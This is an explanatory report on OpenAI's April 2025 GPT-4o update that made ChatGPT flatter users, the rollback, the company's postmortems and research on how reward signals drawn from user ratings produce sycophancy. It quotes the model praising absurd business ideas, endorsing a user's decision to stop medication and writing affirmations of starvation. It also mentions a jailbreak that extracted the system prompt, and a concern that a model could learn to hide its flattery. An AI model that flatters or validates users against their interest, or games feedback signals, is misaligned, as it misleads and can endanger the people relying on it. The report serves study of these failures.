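# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and its cost to OpenAI's reputation

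## What is sycophancy in a chatbot, and what would count as a brand cost?

On 24 and 25 April 2025 the American company OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. This April update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company published two postmortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May, and partly blamed the way it had used users' ratings in training. Whether such obvious flattery damages an AI company's brand is harder to establish, and the answer depends on what counts as flattery and as a brand cost.

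Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she will put her savings into a café that opens only on Mondays, and asks for feedback. A sycophantic assistant might reply, "What a bold, original concept. Trust your instincts." A sensible friend would ask how she could cover the rent with one day of sales a week.

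The idea entered AI research as a worry about training, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to a 2021 essay by Ajeya Cotra. She described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you "short-term happy". In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that language models repeated users' preferred answers back to them. Sharma and colleagues then defined sycophancy as the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, and this definition became popular. It is a little narrow, because it misses the café answer, which contains no false statement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) says sycophancy begins when affirming the user displaces independent judgement, which can happen without any factual error. Warmth, politeness and honest agreement are acceptable under this definition.

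### Praise, agreement and validation

Praise is a favourable verdict on the user or the user's work. Whether it is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who has just done a sum, but not an engineer who has done the same one. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures the excess by scoring the praise in an answer (P), estimating how much the occasion warrants (W), and counting only the surplus, max(0, P − W). W rises when the user does better than expected for someone like them. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 overpraised in 15.1% of its answers and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The subject made a larger difference than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, overpraised in 0.3% of answers about chemistry and 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning, where there is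 no answer key.

Researchers first studied the form of sycophancy in which a chatbot agrees with false claims, since it is the easiest to mark. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that confirms a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Validation means endorsing the user's feelings, plans or conduct. For example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this exchange in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* to show why a test for agreement would miss this kind of sycophancy, since the reply contradicts what the user said but still takes the user's side. They call the wider pattern social sycophancy, and there is no external fact to check it against.

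These forms can occur separately. An assistant can correct someone's arithmetic while calling them brilliant, or confirm an error without praising them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, a 2025 paper, concludes from its experiments that agreement and praise are not a single behaviour inside language models. OpenAI listed "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the April update's effects, alongside flattery. A company could therefore cut the compliments and reduce the jokes about them without reducing the validation.

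### ChatGPT and how OpenAI updated it

ChatGPT is an app and website where people type or speak to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. GPT-4o had been one of its models since May 2024. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the default for many ChatGPT users at the time of the rollback, when OpenAI returned to the preceding version. Many people therefore received the April update without ever having picked GPT-4o from a menu, and the assistant they already used began to behave differently under the same name. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and conceded that one default personality could not suit them all.

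By early May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each through new post-training. Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely.

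Each score is a reward signal. OpenAI uses a weighted combination of several, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Raising the weight on whether users like the answer makes the other signals count for less, even if their own weights stay the same. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out that the Model Spec at the time included the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

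Before a release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks. Experienced model designers also talk with the model and judge how it behaves, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while others keep the old one, and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. An A/B test is a good measure of what people like during the trial, but it doesn't directly measure whether the answers helped them.

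A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. Changing it is the quickest remedy available because it requires no retraining, and OpenAI tried this before the slower rollback.

### Four kinds of brand cost

A brand cost is a loss to the company that results from what people think of it. It can take four forms. The first is complaints and coverage that anyone can see, such as posts, reviews and news articles. The second is a change in public opinion, which has to be measured by asking comparable people the same survey question before and after the event. The third is a change in user behaviour, meaning uninstalls, downloads, return visits and subscriptions. The fourth is action by courts and governments, which covers lawsuits, investigations, official warnings and new laws.

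Complaints appear before the other brand costs and are a poor guide to them. Posting a screenshot takes almost no effort, and ChatGPT has so many users that a tiny minority can dominate the news. One in a thousand of 500 million users is half a million people. Some of the loudest critics may never have been customers. Leaving takes more effort than complaining, since users who switch give up their saved conversations and settled habits.

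A brand's sales can rise even while it faces widespread complaints. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised then-President Donald Trump. Boycott posts and coverage of the boycott far outweighed calls to buy Goya in support. Yet *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, which used household purchase data, found that sales rose by 22%, though the gain disappeared within three weeks. The study found no strong drop in purchases by Goya's core Latino customers, and offers brand loyalty and switching costs as possible reasons. The comparison with a chatbot is loose, because Goya's extra sales came largely from heavily Republican counties, and a faulty product has no similar group of supporters unless some customers like the fault.

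Survey evidence is less reassuring for companies. *Brand crises in the digital age* (Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau, 2018) matched 78 social media "firestorms", sudden bursts of angry posts, against daily survey ratings of the German brands involved. Ratings fell in the short term for 58% of the brands, and 40% suffered long-term damage. Firestorms did more harm when they were about a defective product or service rather than clumsy communication, and when they drew a large volume of posts. The April update was a product fault, and anyone could post a screenshot of it. These results suggest that it could have set off a damaging firestorm, although people have less time to form a lasting opinion of a fault that lasts only days.

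Even measures of user behaviour can disagree about how large a reaction was. At the end of February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War, and many American users objected. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day and one-star reviews 775%. Daily active users in the US fell 13% that Saturday, but were only 2% down on the previous week. Visits to the website were 17% lower that Sunday than a week before. Percentage rises in uninstalls are especially easy to misread, because very few of an app's users delete it on an ordinary day, and three or four times that number is still a small share of users.

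Courts and governments act on a different timetable from customers. A lawsuit requires someone with an injury and a legal claim, and it can come long after ordinary customers have forgotten what annoyed them.

### Why visibility matters

Users can punish a company only for visible sycophancy, the kind ordinary users can recognise. When they don't notice the sycophancy, they take it for a good answer. Flattery between people often has witnesses, who may find it ridiculous. Du and colleagues observe that a chatbot's flattery normally reaches one person in private. It becomes public when someone posts it.

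Sycophancy can easily go unnoticed, as an experiment by Bo and colleagues shows. They had 24 students, all novices in machine learning, fix faulty code with the help of two chatbots that were similar in tone. One endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any difference, 12 said no, five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything like sycophancy. But each student had only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and half recalled chatbots in their daily lives changing answers to agree with them. The experiment also varied only agreement, and effusive praise is probably easier to spot because it is explicit in the wording.

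Economists have a reason to expect that users won't punish a chatbot for agreeing with them. Advice is often a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, so people judge the source partly by whether it confirms what they already think. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* showed that even a perfectly rational reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will rate it higher when its reports fit the reader's expectations. This gives newspapers a motive to slant their reports, though the motive weakens when readers get independent evidence of the truth. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) argues similarly that people check a chatbot's surprising answers but accept confirming ones unchecked, so sycophancy can arise even if nobody rewards agreement as such.

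The effect of sycophancy also depends on what users expect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which the AI has a noisy signal of the truth and a preference, of strength β, for messages that lean the user's way. Users who estimate β correctly adjust for it, so on average their choices are undistorted. Users who underestimate β mistake some of the flattery for evidence. By that logic, a software update that suddenly raised β would mislead even wary users until they revised their expectations. Public mockery may speed up that revision by showing unsuspecting users what to look for.

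Some users test ChatGPT for sycophancy themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments written between July and December 2025 on a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users there detected sycophancy by noticing stock openings ("Perfect", "Fantastic"), feeding ChatGPT deliberately bad ideas, and putting the same question to a rival chatbot. Their memories were less reliable than these tests. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and dated the flattery to versions after May, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own account. Forum members are also keener than most users, so their vigilance is weak evidence of how well ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of other users detect sycophancy.

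People can notice flattery without resenting it. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which people liked a computer's compliments and rated the computer higher, even though they knew the compliments were insincere. Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study found the chatbot's praise irritating, but others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and valued it.

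One hypothesis is that visible flattery drives users away. Once people see that an assistant praises everything, they discount its praise, distrust its advice and use it less. The rival hypothesis is that flattery embarrasses the company but users still prefer it. Cheng and colleagues lean towards the second. Participants in their experiments often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and the researchers doubt that market forces alone will fix the problem. However, the participants were mostly responding to affirmation they had not recognised as such, so the experiments leave open how people respond to flattery they notice.

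Both hypotheses predict loud complaints in April 2025, so the complaints cannot show which is right. If the first is right, survey results and usage should worsen after the April update by more than they normally vary, and people should welcome a less flattering replacement. If the second is right, usage should hold steady, and problems should begin when OpenAI removes the flattery. Averages could also hide a split, with some users leaving in disgust while others grow more attached. Lawsuits are consistent with either hypothesis, because a court can find that a product injured someone whether or not other users enjoyed it.

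## What happened to ChatGPT between 24 April and 2 May 2025?

OpenAI started sending the April update to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. It replaced the 27 March version of GPT-4o. OpenAI staff called the new version HH and the March one GG, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

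On Friday 25 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" in GPT-4o. OpenAI said little about what it meant by personality. Its *Model Release Notes* for that day list better timing in saving memories about the user, stronger problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, meant to make it more proactive. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), the company published no new test scores because such improvements are hard to quantify. A week later OpenAI admitted that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had told users too little about it.

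On the day of the announcement, Altman agreed with a user on X who complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and he promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes him as admitting that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for piling on praise. The April update was at most a day old, so "lately" probably referred to the March version as well.

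### The answers people shared

Over the weekend users filled X and Reddit with screenshots of ChatGPT's praise. Many of them were trying to make the model look foolish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, used deliberately terrible spelling to ask for an estimate of his IQ ("whut wud u says my iq is"). ChatGPT put him "easily in the 130-145 range", above at least 98% of people.

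The most famous example came from a Reddit user who pitched a gag business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). It also described the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift". The advice to invest is harder to excuse than this description, which could be read as playing along with an obvious joke.

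These provocations show how bad an idea could be and still win praise, but they reveal less about how the model treated ordinary requests. The best example of that comes from Sharon Goldman, a reporter at the business magazine Fortune, who was using ChatGPT for work. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on ideas for an outline and getting increasingly extravagant replies, which called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". Goldman admits to enjoying the compliments at first, then wondering whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. Pleasure in the flattery and doubt about the feedback are the two reactions that matter for OpenAI's brand, and Goldman had both.

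*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who told ChatGPT that it had become too sycophantic. ChatGPT agreed, and added that noticing this put the user at "a higher level of self-awareness than most".

A screenshot shows what the model could produce, but not how often it did so. Another user asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, most interesting and most impressive people alive, and it said yes, citing among other things their interest in Japanese kitchen knives. A reporter whose article ran in The Star then asked the same question. ChatGPT called the reporter "one of the most interesting people I know" but didn't go as far as it had with the other user. OpenAI may have changed the model by then, as the reporter suspected. Answers also vary between attempts, and people seldom post unremarkable ones.

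The model's approval also had some limit. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Asking GPT-4o to judge increasingly terrible business ideas*, describes an experiment in which Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, gave GPT-4o worse and worse proposals until it objected, which took about four tries.

Other answers endorsed behaviour that could seriously hurt someone. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations in favour of going hungry, ChatGPT wrote them. Georgetown Law describes another user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." It is unclear whether this user was ill or testing the model. VentureBeat describes a similar exchange in which the user was only pretending to have paranoid delusions. Live Science's *'Annoying'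 version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) says only that ChatGPT "appeared" to tell a Reddit user it was proud of their decision to come off medication. The claim that the model endorsed terrorism has even weaker support, because VentureBeat attributes that description to a user.

A pretended crisis is still a fair test, because ChatGPT receives only text and a person in real danger could have typed the same words. The jokes about business ideas and the answers about medication come from the same tendency to approve whatever the user proposes.

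There is a little evidence that the April update encouraged people who were sincere. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, said that the number of "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" in his inbox rose at least tenfold when the update came out, though he called this "purely anecdotal". His remark appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

### The new system prompt

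Late on Sunday 27 April, about 48 hours after announcing the update, Altman acknowledged the problem more fully. In a post that the technology site BGR quotes, he wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He said the updates also had good parts, and promised some fixes immediately and others during the week.

That night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, called this the "first fix" and wrote that OpenAI had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that the company had since "found an antidote".

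OpenAI did not publish either prompt. An anonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who specialises in getting around restrictions on AI models, had tricked ChatGPT into revealing both, and the software developer Simon Willison then compared them line by line. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the course of a conversation, and to "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new prompt dropped this passage and instructed the model to engage "warmly yet honestly", to be direct, to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and to maintain professionalism and "grounded honesty".

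Leaked prompts may be inaccurate, because a model can garble its instructions when it recites them. But OpenAI later discussed the "vibe" line without disowning it, which suggests that this leak was accurate.

The "vibe" line did not cause the flattery, although many readers concluded that it had, and McLaughlin's post encouraged them to. Their explanation was appealing because a model that copies a user's enthusiasm will sound enthusiastic about the user's ideas. Willison later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line wasn't the cause, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt long before the April update. The line therefore cannot by itself explain a change that began on 24 April, although it may have made the flattery worse.

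OpenAI eventually traced the fault to training, which limits what a new system prompt could do. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that help determine its answers, while a system prompt changes only the text the model reads. A model that follows instructions well will often drop its gushing openings when told to, but the tendency to flatter remains in the weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made this point on X at the time, according to The Decoder. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said soon afterwards that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully.

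The new prompt forbids "ungrounded" flattery, so the model has to judge which praise is grounded. A model that praised the idea of a soggy cereal café is poorly equipped to make that judgment. The quoted lines also mention flattery but not validation, so a model could follow them and still support someone's decision to stop taking their medication.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that a company can tell a model not to be sycophantic but might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If that happened, visible sycophancy and complaints would fall, but users would still get bad advice.

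OpenAI said the new prompt was meant to mitigate "much of the negative impact quickly". It gave no measurements, and it began replacing the model itself the next day.

### The rollback and the postmortems

On Monday 28 April, the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly." The company started the rollback that day and took about 24 hours over it to avoid causing new faults while moving so many users between models. On Tuesday 29 April, Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying customers would follow later that day.

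Nobody therefore used the April update in ChatGPT for more than about five days, and most people probably had it for three or four. A monthly subscriber who disliked the new personality might not have reached a renewal date before OpenAI withdrew it. A monthly usage figure would mix a few days of the update with several weeks of other versions.

OpenAI published a brief first postmortem on the Tuesday. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which had made the model supportive but insincere. It promised further fixes and more control for users, including a choice of several default personalities. Within hours of the rollback, Jang was answering questions from the public on Reddit. She said that the flattery had been unintentional, and that some users had liked the model's outgoing, emoji-heavy style, especially for brainstorming, while others had found it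 off-putting.

OpenAI published a second, much longer postmortem on Friday 2 May, which Altman introduced with the words "we missed the mark". OpenAI gave the dates of the release and the withdrawal, described how it trains and tests its models, and admitted that it had released the update even though some of its own testers thought the model seemed slightly off. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The answer about medication therefore looks more serious than a prank, because some users were sincerely bringing ChatGPT problems of that kind.

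### What users got back

In its first postmortem, OpenAI described the restored model as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". It was more balanced than the April update, but people had been complaining about it for weeks. On 18 April, six days before the new rollout began, a user named Craig Weiss wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met" and would validate anything he said. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces the post among reactions to the April update, so its earlier date is easy to miss. Ars Technica reported on the complaints on 21 April. Briefly's summary of that story, *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone*, dates them back to late March, when OpenAI released GG.

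The software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had already been making fun of OpenAI's models for their sycophancy "for months", and that the latest update had made them even more sycophantic. He had earlier advised users to get an honest opinion of their work by pretending it was someone else's.

Altman had blamed "the last couple" of updates, which included the March version, but the rollback reversed only one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explicitly connect his remark to the March version. They report that OpenAI did not return to an older version because it would have lost the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

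Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as one from November 2024, but this is probably a mistake. OpenAI says in its release notes that it reverted "the most recent update", and the previous GPT-4o update was released on 27 March, which agrees with the New York Times account.

The version of GPT-4o that the rollback restored was itself fairly new to some people. OpenAI had given it to paying customers first and planned to extend it to free users over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025). Some free users may therefore have had it only briefly before the April update. Their ChatGPT had become more flattering twice within about a month, and the rollback undid only the second change.

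The more worrying conversations had also started before the April update. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong. The update cannot have caused the emails, and withdrawing it did not remove their cause.

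Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found "little evidence that anything was actually fixed". Outsiders had no good way to check, because OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes, as Georgetown Law pointed out that July. OpenAI's release notes list only one later change to GPT-4o, to its image generation, before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025. OpenAI had admitted that its notes gave little detail, so it may have made other changes without listing them. If it did not, the version Altman had called "too sycophant-y" stayed in place for another three months.

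## Why did learning from user feedback make the model flatter people?

OpenAI trained the April update partly on users' ratings. Users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it pleased them, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will learn to please users. OpenAI itself blames several changes that had each looked like an improvement.

In the first stage of post-training, a model imitates ideal answers, so it can pick up flattery only from those examples or from the text it learned before them. In reinforcement learning, it learns instead from the scores its own answers receive. Over many rounds, it learns to do whatever regularly raises the score, even if nobody at OpenAI meant to reward it.

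The answers a model writes during training are new, so no user has rated them. Developers usually solve this with a reward model, a second model trained on past ratings to predict how people would rate a new answer. OpenAI has not said how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a score. If it used a reward model, GPT-4o was trained to get high predicted ratings, and any cue that tends to accompany a thumbs-up, such as an enthusiastic opening, could raise the score of a bad answer.

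Thumbs ratings also come from the person who asked the question, usually before they have acted on the answer. The woman who plans to open her café only on Mondays might give a thumbs-up to "Trust your instincts" and discover months later that she can't pay the rent. She also sees only one answer, so she can't compare the praise with a more candid reply. OpenAI calls the thumbs signal "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is a fair assumption when code crashes, but users may also give honest criticism a thumbs-down just because it hurt.

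### OpenAI's explanation

In its postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI said it had developed several candidate improvements for the April update, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. The company believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

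According to OpenAI, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both pushed the model towards agreement and weakened the signal that had restrained it. OpenAI didn't say that the ratings alone caused the flattery. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", which was reasonable caution four days after the rollback began.

But OpenAI did not say what its primary reward signal was, or explain how memory or fresher data, which are not reward signals, could have weakened it. One guess is that they changed the kind of answers the model wrote during training. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so the primary signal may have become worse at distinguishing candour from flattery.

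In its first, much vaguer postmortem three days earlier, OpenAI blamed "short-term feedback" and described learning from thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of teaching its models to follow the Model Spec. In the second, OpenAI said it had added the thumbs signal in the April update. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

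Both descriptions can be true. OpenAI had already mentioned experiments with research methods "based on user feedback" in its August 2024 release notes. It could have used ratings to choose training examples or compare model versions without turning them into a reward signal.

The two postmortems also suggest different remedies. If the problem was short-term feedback, OpenAI needed to measure satisfaction over a longer period, as it promised on 29 April. But people who enjoy flattery may stay satisfied for months. If the problem was a weakened check on sycophancy, OpenAI needed to strengthen that check, whatever period the ratings covered.

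Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave the simplest explanation in the New York Times. They report that OpenAI's teams reviewed what went into the April update and found that the teams had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The article mentions that engineers had also been working on memory, but doesn't blame that work. It appeared about seven months after the rollback, so it may reflect a firmer conclusion inside the company, or it may simplify a messy one. Its explanation is compatible with the 2 May account, because a weight can be too heavy only relative to the other weights.

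### A worked example

These invented numbers show how a small change in weights can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the model writes two answers to the woman with the café. The candid answer includes a question about how she will pay the rent, and scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs. The flattering answer includes praise for her originality, and scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on predicted thumbs. Each answer's total is its primary score times the weight on the primary signal, plus its thumbs score times the weight on thumbs.

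| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one on the primary signal but 0.4 lower on thumbs. The flattering answer therefore wins once the thumbs weight is more than half the primary weight. In the table, the two answers tie when the primary signal has a weight of two thirds and thumbs have a weight of one third. Users' tastes and the answers are the same in every row.

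The example also shows how two changes that are harmless separately might cause trouble together. With a primary weight of 0.7 and no thumbs signal, the candid answer wins easily. Adding the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.3 leaves it ahead, 0.71 to 0.69. If some other change cut the primary signal's effective weight to 0.55, the candid answer would still win without the thumbs signal, 0.44 to 0.33. With both changes, the flattering answer would win, 0.60 to 0.59. A company that tested each change separately would see no problem until it combined them.

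Training can magnify a margin of a few hundredths. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using a standard formula for its ideal result. After training, the probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(kr), where r is the answer's total score and k measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the café model initially gives the two answers equally often, and k is 50. The flattering answer then falls to 27% of replies with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but rises to 88% with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

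The result also depends on how often the model gave the flattering answer before training. If that answer had initially made up only 1% of replies, the same training would have raised it to about 7%. Users were complaining about flattery weeks before the April update, so the training may have amplified an existing tendency. OpenAI has not said whether the new training built on the March version or started again from a base model.

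One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. In the café example, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same penalty applied to flattery would be 0.04, exactly the flattering answer's lead. This remedy requires a detector that recognises unwarranted agreement, even when it is only implied, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a real model.

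### Do people's ratings favour agreement?

The worked example assumes that users rate flattery above candour. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this assumption in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then calculated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

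Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared the reward model's scores for persuasive answers that agreed with the user and true answers that corrected the user. The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the true answer also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

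Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues had another model write up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so human ratings can't have been its only source.

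A larger study from Meta gives the assumption weaker support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human choices in three public datasets and used a language model to grade 41,783 exchanges. The grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, which earlier work had often ignored. On a sample of 299 answers, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

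People chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the crowdworker dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

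Much of this preference was also for agreement with users who were right. When the user had made a correct factual claim, raters in the crowdworker dataset and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They add that a model could still learn the wrong lesson from agreeing with correct users if it comes to associate agreement with reward.

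Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three datasets to ChatGPT's thumbs data, because its voters are ordinary users choosing the answer they prefer. It also gives OpenAI's explanation the most support. When users made unjustified claims about morality or their dealings with other people, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The margin in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Arena voters at least see a second answer, which ChatGPT users clicking a thumb usually don't. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, so we can't tell from their results how much flattery each dataset would produce.

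Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that ratings produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may believe a false claim in the prompt. This could explain such differences, because users who give a thumbs up or down are rating answers to their own prompts, whereas companies often pay other people to rate answers.

Their experiments do show that many reward models give higher scores to agreement on some questions and to correction on others. For each prompt, which contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. Selecting more aggressively for high scores made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. This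 may help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published an experiment that closely resembles what OpenAI did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on an answer. Users did this for about one answer in a thousand. The team then trained three versions of a Llama model, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a different weight on hearts for each (0, 0.1 or 0.3).

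In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a lower weight raised their rate by 9.7%, and giving them a higher weight raised it by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores also fell. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so more accurate answers could not bring in many more hearts.

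The version that gave hearts the most weight also began saying goodbye in the middle of conversations, because users often put a heart on a friendly farewell. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, four times the share without the heart signal. Han and colleagues suggest that a future system could count hearts only when an answer is already helpful enough. In the café example, a minimum primary score of 0.7 would rule out the flattering answer however much users liked it.

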